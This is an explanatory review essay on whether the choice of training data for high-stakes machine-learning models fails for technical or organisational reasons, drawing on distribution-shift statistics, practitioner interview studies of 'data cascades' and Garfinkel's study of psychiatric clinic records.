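# Is data selection in high-stakes machine learning a technical problem or an organisational one?

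## What is data selection, and what would make it an organisational problem?

Data selection means choosing what a machine-learning model learns from. This includes the outcome to predict, the data sources, which records to keep, and the labels, which are the recorded answers the model learns to reproduce. These choices matter most in high-stakes uses, where an error can seriously harm a person's health, safety, liberty or livelihood. Hospitals use machine-learning models to decide which patients get extra attention, and courts use them when deciding whom to release before trial. Such models often perform worse in use than in testing, and one common reason is that the data used to build them do not match the cases they are applied to.

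Researchers disagree about whether data selection is a technical or an organisational problem. Statisticians have studied mismatched data for decades and have many tools for it. Others argue that the mismatch comes from how institutions keep records and reward work, and that a statistician who sees only the finished dataset gets involved too late.

### How a model learns from examples

A clinic might want to know which of its patients are likely to fall seriously ill in the coming year, so that a nurse can ring them early. The clinic has little data of its own, so a supplier builds a risk model from the records of a large city hospital. For each past patient, the supplier has features, x (age, blood pressure, diagnoses, earlier visits), and a label, y, which here is whether the patient had an emergency admission within twelve months.

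Supervised learning searches for a rule f that makes f(x) as close as possible to y. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes the standard procedure. A loss function measures each error, for instance as the squared difference (y − f(x))², and training picks, from a family of candidate rules, the one with the lowest average loss on the examples. The clinic cares about the average loss on future patients, but nobody can compute that, so developers use the average over past patients instead. A flexible rule can also fit chance patterns in its examples, so developers hold back a random part of the records, the test set, and report the score on that.

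Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) distinguish two algorithms in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*. The training algorithm takes the whole dataset and produces the prediction algorithm, which takes one patient's x and returns a guess at y. Our clinic receives only the prediction algorithm. The supplier keeps the records and most of the knowledge about them.

The supplier selected the data before any of this ran. It chose emergency admission as the outcome, though it could have used a doctor's rating of need. It used data from one hospital, dropped patients with no blood pressure reading, and took the labels from admission codes that clerks had entered for other purposes. The training algorithm cannot check these choices.

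### The training data and the population of use

The features x and labels y in the training data have a joint distribution, p_train(x, y). Their distribution in the population of use, meaning the people, places and conditions on which the finished model will be used, is p_use(x, y). The standard procedure assumes that these two distributions are the same. A difference between them is called a distribution shift.

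Now imagine everyone in the region who might have ended up in the hospital's records, with distribution p(x, y). Let S be 1 for those who did and 0 for those who did not. The training data then follow p(x, y | S=1), and Bayes' rule gives

p_train(x, y) = p(x, y | S=1) = p(x, y) × P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1).

If the clinic's patients are representative of that region, p equals p_use, and any mismatch between the records and p_use comes from the factor P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1). This factor equals one for everybody only when every kind of patient had the same chance of entering the records.

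A joint distribution factors as p(x) × p(y | x), where p(x) is how common each kind of patient is and p(y | x) is how likely the outcome is for that kind. The mismatch can be in either factor. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) expresses the total shift exactly as the sum of a shift in the features and a shift in the outcome given the features. Both terms are zero when selection is purely random.

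### Three faults

The simplest fault is the wrong mix of cases, where p(x) differs and p(y | x) does not. Suppose the supplier's model is right for 95% of urban patients and 70% of rural ones. The hospital's records are 90% urban, and so, near enough, is any test set drawn from them at random. The model scores

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

Half of the clinic's patients are rural, and for them together the figure is

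0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

The model makes 175 mistakes per thousand patients, rather than the 75 expected from the test, and 150 of them affect rural patients. The model and the course of illness within each group are the same in both calculations. Only the proportion of patients from each group has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift.

A single overall score can make a model look better or worse than it is for a particular subgroup. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch national registry to study predictions of death after a heart-valve procedure. They looked at external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or time not used to build it, and grouped the new patients by how closely they resembled the original ones. In some settings, an acceptable overall score hid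 a clinically relevant failure in one subgroup. In others, the overall score was poor, but the model did as well for some subgroups as it had on the original patients.

The relation between features and outcome can also differ between populations. Two patients may have the same age, blood pressure and history, but one lives in the city, ten minutes from the hospital, and goes in at the first chest pain, while the other lives in the country, two hours away, and waits. They have the same features x but different chances of an emergency admission, so p(y | x) differs between city and country. Collecting more city records would only give a more precise estimate of the relation in the city.

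The two faults can look identical because both show up as a drop in accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) examines a model that predicts employment from census data. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% of the time in Maryland. The paper's method compares the model's errors in the two states on the kinds of people common in both. If the model does worse on them in Maryland, the relation between features and employment has changed, and the developer may need newly labelled Maryland data or additional features. If it does equally well on them, Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model handles badly, and the developer can reweight the existing data or survey the groups that are rare in West Virginia.

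Selection can also make the relation between inputs and outcomes in the training data differ from the real one. Dockès and colleagues give a toy example in which a model estimates tumour volume from a scan whose brightness depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent. If low-dose scans rarely enter the dataset, a given brightness goes with a smaller tumour in the training data than among patients at large, and the model will tend to underestimate tumour volume. Discarding noisy images based on the image alone would not have changed p(y | x), the distribution of tumour volume given the image.

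*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports a more severe case from interviews with 16 practitioners in nine organisations. One, who works with data from vehicle fleets, explained that the worst crashes destroy the recorder. A team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which this person estimated contains 95% of the fatal accidents. Here S depends on the outcome itself, and more recording with the same hardware will not help.

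Medicine and the courts have a less visible version of this problem in selective labels, which exist only for the cases that an institution chose to examine or treat. If the clinic's label were a diagnosis, only patients whom a doctor had sent for a test would have one. If the doctor used only the record to decide whom to test, the tested patients would be unrepresentative, but p(y | x) would be unchanged. If the doctor also responded to a grey face or a frightened spouse, and recorded neither, tested patients would be sicker than untested patients with identical records, and the model would learn the wrong relation. Ludwig and Mullainathan think this problem is close to universal. Judges, for example, rely on much more information than any algorithm receives.

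The remaining fault is a label that measures something other than the outcome of interest. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write y* for that outcome and y for the proxy label recorded in its place. For example, cost of care stands in for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance. Our clinic wants to find serious illness but has data on emergency admissions. This fault can be present even when p_train and p_use agree perfectly, and testing doesn't reveal it because the test set contains the same y. A score of 92.5% would measure how well the model predicts admissions. The label has poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

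### Good data for what?

Nobody can therefore call the city hospital's records good or bad without saying what they are for. They may be excellent for billing, for example. Information systems researchers reached this view long before the current wave of machine learning. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, defined data quality as fitness for use by the people who use the data, then asked such people what data quality meant to them. Early respondents listed 179 attributes, and 355 business-school alumni later rated a list of 118 for importance. The researchers reduced these ratings to twenty dimensions and kept fifteen, which they grouped into four categories.

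Accuracy ranked highest. But one category held the qualities that depend on the task, such as relevance, timeliness and a suitable amount of data. Wang and Strong had expected completeness to belong with accuracy, but twelve of the eighteen people who sorted the cards grouped it with relevance. This makes sense for the clinic, where a file of 90% urban patients is complete for one purpose and badly incomplete for another. Wang and Strong also describe an investment firm whose managers believed their data were perfect because the data were accurate. Users complained that they could not judge the sources, that some figures arrived too late, and that they could not always tell dollars from yen or thousands from millions.

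Historians and sociologists find human decisions at an earlier stage, when the data are made. Gitelman and Jackson (2013), introducing *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, argue that data never simply exist; somebody has to generate them and decide beforehand what will count as an entry. A blood pressure reading is in the file because a nurse had a cuff, a reason to use it and a box to type the number into. In the notation above, people's decisions shape x and y as well as S. Good data are made this way too, and Gitelman and Jackson add that they do not think objectivity is bad or mythical. Knowing that people made a dataset tells us where to look for faults, but not whether there are any or whether a statistician could fix them.

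### Three claims

The question in the title therefore needs to be split into three. Someone who calls data selection an organisational problem may mean that faults in the data have organisational causes, such as budgets, incentives, divisions of labour and habits of record-keeping. They may mean that technical checks miss the faults. Or they may mean that the only remedy is to change who does what and who is accountable for it.

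People who hold one of these views often hold all three, but one can be true without the others. The supplier may have used city records because they were cheap, which is an organisational cause, yet a competent analyst may still spot the urban skew in an afternoon and correct for it. The crash recorder fails for physical reasons, but filling the gap may take an agreement with the police to share their accident reports. And a check can correctly show that the model fails rural patients without solving the problem, because no rural records exist and somebody has to find the money to collect them.

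A rough test for the claim about causes is whether the fault would still have occurred in a different institution with the same statistical knowledge. If different incentives or record-keeping would have prevented it, its cause is at least partly organisational. This test is easy to pass, because an institution with enough money and time could prevent nearly any fault. The claim is interesting only when it includes the specific arrangement at fault and an explanation of why capable people working within it keep producing the same bad data.

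Ludwig and Mullainathan show that a sensible position can combine both views. Writing about criminal justice, they trace the failures of algorithms to human decisions about how to build and deploy them. They attribute much of what goes wrong to econometric problems that builders overlook, partly because regulation gives them little reason to take care. On this account, the fault is technical, it has an organisational cause, and the remedy is partly technical and partly organisational.

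### The case for a statistical cure

The contrary view is that each of the three faults is a statistical problem with a statistical solution. Developers can reweight the data if the mix is wrong, gather labels where the model will be used if the relation has changed, and predict a better label if the current one is a poor proxy. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, expressed this view in December 2019: "Bias in data can be fixed" (quoted in Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI*, 2019).

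The article LeCun endorsed makes a serious argument. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compared two studies of racial discrimination that he had helped to run. Detecting bias among employers took months of sending out fictitious résumés and waiting for calls, whereas bias in a health-care algorithm could be detected by statistical analysis. The algorithm used spending as its measure of sickness and so understated the needs of black patients. An ordinary test set cannot reveal a wrong label like this, but the researchers found it using a separate measure of sickness. They soon had a prototype without the bias, and so did the manufacturer.

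The most ambitious recent work on the other two faults is *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026). It estimates how a model will perform at a new site before any outcomes are recorded there, even when the original labels are selective. The core of the method is the calculation that gave 82.5% above. Let μ(x) be the model's average loss among labelled patients with features x at the original site. The expected loss at the new site is the average of μ(x) over the patients there. The full estimator also corrects for errors in its estimated components. On a database of health records, it tracked the true loss more closely than methods that handle only a shifted patient mix or only selective labels.

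The calculation needs four assumptions. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of getting a label, and every kind found in the new place must be reasonably represented in the old one. Whether a patient has a label must depend only on recorded features, and patients with the same features must face the same risk in both places. Ulichney and Coston state that researchers cannot directly test the last two with the data. The grey face and the two-hour drive are examples of how those two can fail. Somebody has to know about such details, probably a nurse or a doctor at one of the two sites.

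How much this weakens the contrary view depends on how hard it is to find out. It does little damage if a phone call to the ward is enough, and more if developers can't get the data for the calculation. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the second situation as common in medicine, with developers building a model at one hospital without patient-level data from the others at the time of training. Newer models have not removed the difficulty. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that large general-purpose models of health records still routinely lose a substantial part of their performance when moved from one institution to another.

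Mullainathan made his optimism conditional on regulation that did not exist, including a duty to store the data that went into an algorithm and a well-funded agency whose auditors would examine that data. So even the best-known advocate of the easy fix wanted institutions to change first. Whether institutions must change first is an empirical question, and the evidence is scattered. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study of practitioners in the European Union, finds strong technical methods in one literature and reports of organisational and cultural barriers in another, with only weak connections between the two.

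## What do practitioners say goes wrong with data?

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 practitioners who build models for high-stakes uses: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers, all at Google, conducted the interviews between May and July 2020. Nineteen of the practitioners worked on health and ten on food and farming, while the others worked on subjects such as credit, road safety and wildlife. Just over half were at startups. The interviews lasted about 75 minutes each and were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had a fixed list of topics but followed up on whatever came out.

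Most of the interviewees described a fault that entered the data early, went unnoticed, and did damage long afterwards, once later work had been built on it. The researchers call this a data cascade. In the clinic example, suppose the supplier drops every patient with no blood pressure reading, and these are mostly people who seldom see a doctor. The model learns nothing about these patients, and the test set has none of them either, because it is drawn from the same records. A year later the clinic's nurses notice that the predictions are poor for patients who rarely come in, and the supplier has to collect new records and start again.

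Of the 53 practitioners, 92% reported at least one data cascade and 45.3% reported two or more. In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a shorter account of the same work, Sambasivan (2021) writes that cascades usually start when a team defines and collects its data.

### What set the cascades off

Sambasivan and colleagues grouped the cascades by what triggered them. The most common trigger, which 54.7% of interviewees reported, was that the physical world was messier than the training data. Three quarters of interviewees captured data with hardware such as cameras or sensors. Teams often gathered training data under controlled conditions, because clean data produce good scores, and then used the model in places where lenses collect dust and wind moves the equipment. Developers in India who used camera images to detect traffic violations found that the slightest camera movement could make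 the system fail. Another Indian developer warned that a model could mistake a drop of oil on an image for cancer.

Changes in the environment can cause errors even when the equipment stays the same. One American team looked for landslides by comparing images from before and after, and its model confused them with new houses, new roads and growing vegetation. Cascades of this kind took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. A few teams guarded against them by deliberately adding noisy images to the training data. One practitioner said this often lowers the quality of the dataset but improves the model, which fits Wang and Strong's definition of quality as fitness for use.

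Too little domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the field of application, came next at 43.4%. Developers had to decide which records to discard, which values to correct and what counted as the right label, often in fields they did not know. For example, a team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After deployment, the patrollers meant to use it told the developers that the predicted locations were wrong. The developers worked further with the patrollers and learned that most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrollers were already short of people, so a wrong prediction could draw them to one area and leave another open to poachers.

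Expertise also matters for labels. A practitioner in credit assessment, also in India, estimated that 10 to 15% of insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims were wrong. Nobody could correct them, and two assessors might disagree about the same claim. A model trained on those decisions learns to reproduce the errors.

Conflicting rewards triggered cascades for 32.1% of the interviewees. Developers often needed nurses, farmers or patrollers to record data on top of their ordinary work, for little or no extra pay. Some field workers made data up. The founder of an Indian health startup recounted a conversation with a community health worker who had once collected good data but had lost the motivation. The worker's salary was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of data quality and had never risen. In an American wildlife project, data collectors often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then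 logged a position every hour instead of every five minutes and ruined the data for the model.

Higher pay did not always solve this. In a few projects that offered high payments, workers sometimes collected too much of one kind of data and skewed the dataset. One Indian health researcher got better results by showing field partners the quality of their data while they were still recording it.

The remaining trigger, poor documentation, affected 20.8% of practitioners. An American robotics team lost four months of medical data because the records lacked basic descriptions and collaborators had changed their structure without understanding the context. Good notes could prevent such losses. Two practitioners working on aquaculture, who had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic sea, planned the recording in advance and took thorough field notes. When a fault appeared later, a note of when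 they had stopped for lunch helped them find it and save a large part of the dataset.

Counting each trigger once for each person who reported it gives 80 reports. Of these, 51 concern expertise, rewards or documentation, which all depend on how people divide, reward and record their work. The other 29 are harder to classify. For example, wind will move a camera whatever the company's incentives are, but the team chooses whether to train only on pictures from cameras that stay still.

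### Differences between regions

The triggers varied a good deal from place to place. The table shows how many people reported each trigger to Sambasivan and colleagues.

| Trigger | India (23 people) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy physical world | 13 (56.5%) | 6 (42.9%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Too little domain expertise | 11 (47.8%) | 8 (57.1%) | 4 (25%) |
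| Conflicting rewards | 7 (30.4%) | 8 (57.1%) | 2 (12.5%) |
| Poor documentation | 4 (17.4%) | 5 (35.7%) | 2 (12.5%) |

The most likely explanation is that teams got their data in different ways. Practitioners in the United States mostly used existing data, such as satellite images, sensor readings and public datasets. Most of those in India and the African countries had to collect data from scratch with partners in the field. Teams that used satellite images did not have to motivate health workers to collect data, but they had other problems. One American clean-energy team trained its model on satellite data from the Northeast and could not apply the model to the intended location, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different.

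These are small groups, and one person in the African group counts for seven percentage points. The difference in the physical-world row could easily be chance. The difference in conflicting rewards is harder to dismiss. If the interviewees were random samples of developers in each region, a gap as wide as eight in 14 against two in 16 would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But they were not random samples, and the regions also differed in subject matter. The American projects leaned towards ecology, climate and well-being, the others towards small loans, health care and farming. Still, this is the closest the study comes to a comparison, and it fits the idea that how a team obtains its data affects which faults the team encounters.

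### Why capable people keep producing bad data

An organisational explanation has to account for why good engineers keep making the same mistakes. Sambasivan and colleagues start with prestige. New models bring publications and citations, which help people get jobs, while careful data work is slow and hard to track, and earns little credit. The paper's title quotes a health-care practitioner in India, who said "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work". Clients and funders were also reluctant to pay for good data collection but expected what interviewees described as magic, and some practitioners responded by tuning their models to look good in a demonstration.

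Machine learning courses make this worse because they mostly use small, clean datasets that somebody else prepared, so students practise building models but rarely practise collecting data. An American professor among the interviewees said that computer scientists never receive training in data collection. Yet 74% of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch. Many admitted that they were unprepared, and some gave up on projects as a result. Someone whose training and career had focused on models might have to organise a survey of farmers or explain to doctors why a ten-minute recording matters.

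Teams had no standard measure of data quality, so they judged their data by the accuracy of the finished model, which hid problems with the data. A poaching model, for example, can fit a narrow and misleading set of records perfectly. Teams also learn the accuracy only after they have spent their collection budget. An engineer who improves the data therefore has no immediate result to show a manager, while one who improves the model can show a better score the same day.

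All this is plausible, but the evidence that prestige causes bad data comes only from the accounts of practitioners who had bad data. The study did not compare teams that rewarded data work with teams that did not.

### What the 92% measures

The 92% is the share of people who reported a cascade, not a failure rate, and one person may have worked on many projects. Someone who has worked on eleven projects, each with a one-in-five chance of a cascade, has a 91% chance (1 − 0.8¹¹) of having seen at least one. The figure also does not reflect the severity of the cascades, which ranged from wasted effort to harm to the people the system was supposed to help.

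The researchers coded each transcript for the experiences the person described, developing the categories as they went and settling differences through discussion. They did not calculate how often independent coders would agree, because they considered the codes part of their process and not its product. Many qualitative researchers take this position, which is reasonable when the aim is to discover what kinds of fault exist, but less reasonable when the results are percentages with a decimal place.

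The 75-minute interviews covered topics including data quality, its later effects and incentives, so interviewees were likely to report some trouble with data. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, personal contacts and referrals, and had no comparison group of low-stakes projects. The study therefore cannot show that cascades are more common where the stakes are high, or that data problems do more damage than, for example, bad management.

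Another limitation matters more for the organisational claim. The researchers interviewed developers, founders and technical leads, but not the health workers, nurses or patrollers who recorded the data. A startup founder relayed the health worker's complaint about pay. Some developers blamed their partners' limited understanding of data, but a nurse who has to type in readings while a patient waits might have blamed the developers for designing the task badly.

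These objections don't undermine the individual cases. Estimating how common a fault is requires a representative sample, but one well-described case is enough to show that it can happen. The poaching case also passes the rough test for an organisational cause, because a team with the same statistical knowledge would probably have learned that most of the attacks were missing if it had worked with the patrollers from the start. The study doesn't show how many of the other cascades would pass.

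### Could the teams have avoided them?

Sambasivan and colleagues think most of the cascades were avoidable. They report that the teams with the fewest cascades had feedback at each step of the project, ran their models often and worked closely with domain experts and field partners. These teams also documented their data clearly and kept checking incoming data. If these habits caused the low number of cascades, that would be good evidence for an organisational remedy.

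The observation cannot establish this, because the paper does not say how many such teams there were or how few cascades they had. Part of the pattern is also true by definition, since poor documentation is one of the four triggers and a team with clear documentation will therefore have fewer cascades of that kind.

Resources could explain much of the rest. A team with money, time and a helpful expert nearby can get feedback at every step, and would probably have fewer faults for other reasons too. The paper calls cascades avoidable, but says that avoiding them also depended on things outside a team's control, including access to experts, money, relaxed deadlines and stable regulation. Its claim is therefore closer to saying that a well-funded team in a favourable place can avoid them.

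Cascades are also hard to detect. The worst went unnoticed for years, so a team that reports few may not have found its own yet. Teams that check their data constantly should find more faults than others, so their real advantage could be larger than it looks. Nobody can tell from the interviews which effect is stronger.

A better test would introduce these habits in some teams and not in others, preferably at random, and count faults the same way in both groups. Researchers rarely do this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to make AI fair, safe and transparent, and only two of them used controlled experiments.

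Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about whether data problems can be avoided. For *The Grind for Good Data*, they interviewed 19 Korean-speaking practitioners from 13 organisations and asked each to map out the steps for building a dataset. They describe the struggles in this work as inevitable.

Many of the practitioners' examples are trade-offs. One practitioner reduced the number of label types so that annotators, who label the data, could work faster, and accepted that the labels would describe the world less well. Another pointed out that a strict rule for ambiguous cases makes annotators more consistent but can lead them to repeat the same mistake. Teams also had to choose between a cheap dataset for one model and a more expensive, reusable one. A manager with a larger budget has better options but still has to make these choices.

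The two studies disagree less than their wording suggests. A team has to choose between speed and detail, but it can avoid discovering two years later that it chose badly. The studies also differ partly because the researchers treat different things as problems. All 19 practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed described data construction as repeated revision, in which a team trains a model, looks at its errors and goes back to change the labels or collect more examples. Sambasivan and colleagues list costly repetition among the harms of a cascade, so some of what they counted may be what others regard as the normal way to build a dataset.

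Much of the work in the Korean study had lower stakes, so it also helps make up for the missing comparison group. The projects included recognising ticked boxes on forms, searching for clothes and synthesising singing voices. Similar organisational problems still appeared. A translation team had to write test sets for languages its members did not know. A data manager found that annotators worked better after learning what the data were for, and some developers in the earlier study similarly thought their field partners should have known more about the project. This suggests that high stakes make these faults more harmful without causing them. Sambasivan and colleagues suspected that the problems extend to all AI development.

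Cha and colleagues put more weight on individual skill. Their interviewees relied on intuition gained from looking at a lot of data, and one sometimes set aside a day to go through images one by one before deciding which belonged in the test set. Such knowledge is hard to turn into software or a company procedure, and a team can lose it when one experienced person leaves.

### Other explanations for failure

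Both sets of researchers asked specifically about data, so the problems they heard about were data problems. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked more broadly why AI projects fail. Its report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years of experience. The report lists five causes. The first is that people misunderstand, or fail to communicate, the problem that AI is supposed to solve, and a lack of suitable data is listed separately. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* summarises the first cause by saying that managers lack detailed technical skills and data scientists lack the full business context, so a team can build a model that is just far enough off the point to be useless.

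This may understate the importance of data, because the two causes overlap. Choosing the outcome to predict is part of data selection. If a clinic's manager asks for the patients most in need and the supplier builds a model that predicts emergency admissions, RAND could classify the failure under leadership, while Sambasivan and colleagues could classify it under domain expertise. The reported proportions therefore depend heavily on how researchers classify such cases. The RAND interviews still support the view that much of the trouble starts before anyone has a dataset to check.

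Press coverage of the report focused on a different number. TechSpot wrote that, according to the report, 80% of all AI projects fail, but RAND had taken this figure from other people's estimates. Interviews with 65 experienced engineers can suggest why projects fail, but not how often.

### Faults in teams that take data seriously

Low prestige may not be the main cause of bad data, because problems also occur where companies value data work. In the 2026 interviews by Gopinath and colleagues, nine of the 16 practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, where data practices are mature. They still described faults that spread. For example, an uneven mix of regions in the training data later led to a directional bias in how a model drove.

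Part of their explanation is organisational. Each team was responsible for its own data source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for how they connected, so a fault could pass through several stages that all looked correct. This differs from the account in the cascades study because giving data work more prestige would not fix the problem. The people at each stage may be careful and well rewarded and still miss a fault that is visible only to someone who can see two stages at once.

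The rest of the explanation is more technical. Older driving systems had separate parts for perceiving the road, planning a route and controlling the car, so an engineer could test each part. A newer kind goes directly from camera images to steering, and when it makes a mistake, the engineer has to find the cause by experiment. The volume of data also makes errors hard to find. One engineer described laser scans in which annotators had put lane markings in the wrong place. Automatic checks could not detect the error, and there were too many scans for people to inspect. The team used a trained model to look for suspicious labels, which has its own weaknesses.

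Gopinath and colleagues name five conditions behind the problems they heard about. Two are organisational. Companies reuse data for purposes nobody had in mind when collecting it, and they divide up responsibility for its quality. The other three are the volume of data, the way data becomes part of a model's behaviour, and new kinds of data, such as the memory an AI agent builds up as it works. Even this last condition has an organisational side. One practitioner described a coding agent that responded strangely until somebody cleared its memory, and the researchers found that no role was responsible for such memory.

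The evidence for some of these points is thin. The paper cites two interviewees for the gap in responsibility, and only three interviewees discussed agent memory in depth. One researcher did all the coding, and the authors describe the five conditions as their interpretation, not as proven causes. But the study is evidence against any explanation that relies on prestige alone.

In late 2023, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues surveyed 47 practitioners in the United States who had worked on language technologies such as speech recognition and virtual assistants. Their results, reported in *Advancing Data Equity* (2025), suggest how responsibility for data is divided in practice. Of these practitioners, 76.6% had experience collecting or annotating training data, but only 23.4% had experience reducing bias in it. When asked about seeking varied data, 28 of the 47 said it did not apply to their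 role or was not a consideration.

Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as neutrality towards harm, but it may also reflect an ordinary division of labour. An annotator on a short contract has no say over whose voices the company records, and can truthfully reply that the question does not apply. Training might help people who have never thought about bias, but people who have no authority over the data need someone to give them that authority or take responsibility for it instead.

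The survey also found a difference between what people say they value and what they experience at work. When asked how they judged annotators, 68.1% of respondents chose annotation quality and 31.9% chose speed. But in a follow-up discussion with five practitioners, one who had been an annotator for about two years recalled that speed had mattered much more because of deadlines. Another comment was that a company will first look for the most data at the lowest cost and only then consider diversity. The sample is small, the researchers had not validated all their questions, and they chose the five practitioners partly for their evident interest in the subject. The remarks are therefore better evidence of how pressure from deadlines and costs works than of how common it is.

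Responsibility becomes still more divided when developers start from a pre-trained model, which another organisation has trained on a large general dataset. The robotics team in the cascades study could ask its collaborators what they had changed, but a developer who downloads a model may have nobody to ask. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who reuse pre-trained models and surveyed 86 practitioners. The developers were well aware that AI can fail, but their practices were often inadequate, particularly when preparing a project and choosing a model. Poor documentation was one of the obstacles. The study covers general software and excludes strictly safety-critical systems.

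### Changes since 2020

The Google interviews took place in 2020, and some of what they describe has changed. Deng and colleagues reviewed research published from 2019 to August 2025 and found that the earlier studies often described documentation as absent or improvised. In the more recent studies, documentation is more standard, specialists often do it, and a few companies include it in staff performance targets. Awareness has grown too. Most of the evidence for these changes compares different groups of people at different times, but one study in the review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

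Priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often put responsible AI work behind other development. The review describes teams with too few people and too little time, and companies that assign engineers to building models first. Startups struggle more than large firms. Many available tools examine a model's output and offer little help with earlier stages such as annotation or the first exploration of a dataset. These findings cover responsible AI in general, not only data selection, but they match what the practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues about money, deadlines and late measurement.

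The 120 papers are not fully independent evidence, because interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies and many of the papers therefore share the weaknesses of self-report. Only nine included participants from Asia, so it is hard to say whether the conditions that developers described in India in 2020 still hold. Deng and colleagues also excluded studies that looked only at public-sector developers, which leaves out much of the work inside the welfare offices and police forces whose records are used to train high-stakes models.

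## How do institutional records come to misrepresent the cases a model must judge?

Welfare offices, police forces and hospitals keep records to get their own work done. Machine-learning developers later use the same records to answer different questions, so a file that serves its keepers well can still lead to errors in a model. Sociologists ran into this problem decades earlier, when they tried to use such files for research.

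### Good reasons for bad records

*„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000) describes an attempt to find out how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose its patients. It is the German edition of a 1967 essay on "good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records. The researchers wanted to follow applicants from first contact through intake and examination to treatment, and see who dropped out at each stage. They had free access to the clinic's files. After a first trial, they decided that only sociology graduates could code them, and let these coders infer what the files did not state.

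Many details were still missing from the files. Across 661 cases, the coders could read the patient's sex directly from the file 99.5% of the time and age 91.2% of the time. But they found nothing about occupation in 55.6% of cases, race in 59.5% or education in 60.7%. Income and work history appeared so rarely that the researchers stopped trying to record them. Even the reason for rejecting an applicant, among the most important details for a study of selection, was missing about a fifth of the time.

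Garfinkel argued that gaps in clinic records arose because staff followed the clinic's own rules about how to work. He rejected carelessness as the explanation because the same gaps appeared in clinic after clinic and survived serious attempts to close them. Time was one reason for the gaps. A nurse could note age and sex at a glance but needed an interview to get a work history, and every proposal for better records raised the question of how much of the nurse's time it would take. Staff also had to collect information for future purposes that nobody could name, which gave them little reason to be thorough. And they knew that somebody might use the file to check on them, so they thought carefully about what to leave out.

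Forms can also distort cases. A clinician may face a yes-or-no question about a patient for whom neither answer is right. A note in the margin would help, but with so many such questions and patients, a clinician who wants to be useful ticks a box and misrepresents the case. Garfinkel also observed that a small change in the clinic's procedures can change what the words on a form mean, even though the text stays the same. For a model, this is a distribution shift within a single column of data, and it can't be detected from the column's name.

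The main explanation is what the files were for. Garfinkel contrasts them with "actuarial" records, of which a record of instalment payments is the standard example. Such a record uses fixed terms, anyone who knows the rules can read it, and an omission is obvious because the balance no longer adds up. The clinic's files worked more like a contract. Staff collected papers so that, if anyone with authority asked, they could put together an account showing that the clinic had treated the patient properly. Nobody could know in advance which papers such an account would need. An outsider saw only gaps in a patchy file that a clinician could read easily if they knew the patient, the colleagues who wrote the notes and the clinic's habits.

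Firmer management might not fix these records. Garfinkel thought that even a large number of extra record-keepers would not be enough, because the clinic had to be able to justify its treatment before it could serve research. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one clinic. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that staff record what they act on. For instance, the files nearly always named the clinician who handled the first contact (96.4%). Either explanation should make a developer cautious, because how completely a field is filled in depends on how much the institution needed it for its own work, which did not include training a model.

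Completed fields can mislead, as well as missing ones. In *The contextual nature of medical information*, Berg and Goorman (1999) argue that information is always entangled with the setting that produced it, so connecting the computers is not enough to make hospital data usable for research and administration. Information can be separated from its setting, but this takes work, and they propose as a law that the further information has to travel, the more work it takes. They then ask who has to do this work and who benefits from it.

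Galster (2013), in *Production-Contextual Clinical Information*, sat in on five morning conferences of heart doctors at a Copenhagen hospital and recorded every piece of supplementary information about a patient that came up. Of the 206 pieces, 54 (26%) concerned how someone had obtained other information. The doctors asked where a colleague had done an examination, how old a heart tracing was, and whether a specialist had performed the heart scan. The answers could change a decision. One doctor doubted a patient's account of his medication because the patient had seemed ill at ease. Another would not base a risky procedure on a test from a different hospital.

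The study covered one department, and Galster did the counting alone. But 26% is probably too low, as the paper points out, because the doctors knew each other. When one of them said who had done a test, the others already knew how far to trust the result. A supplier that trains a model on the hospital's database gets the result and perhaps a staff number, but not the doctors' knowledge of how far to trust it.

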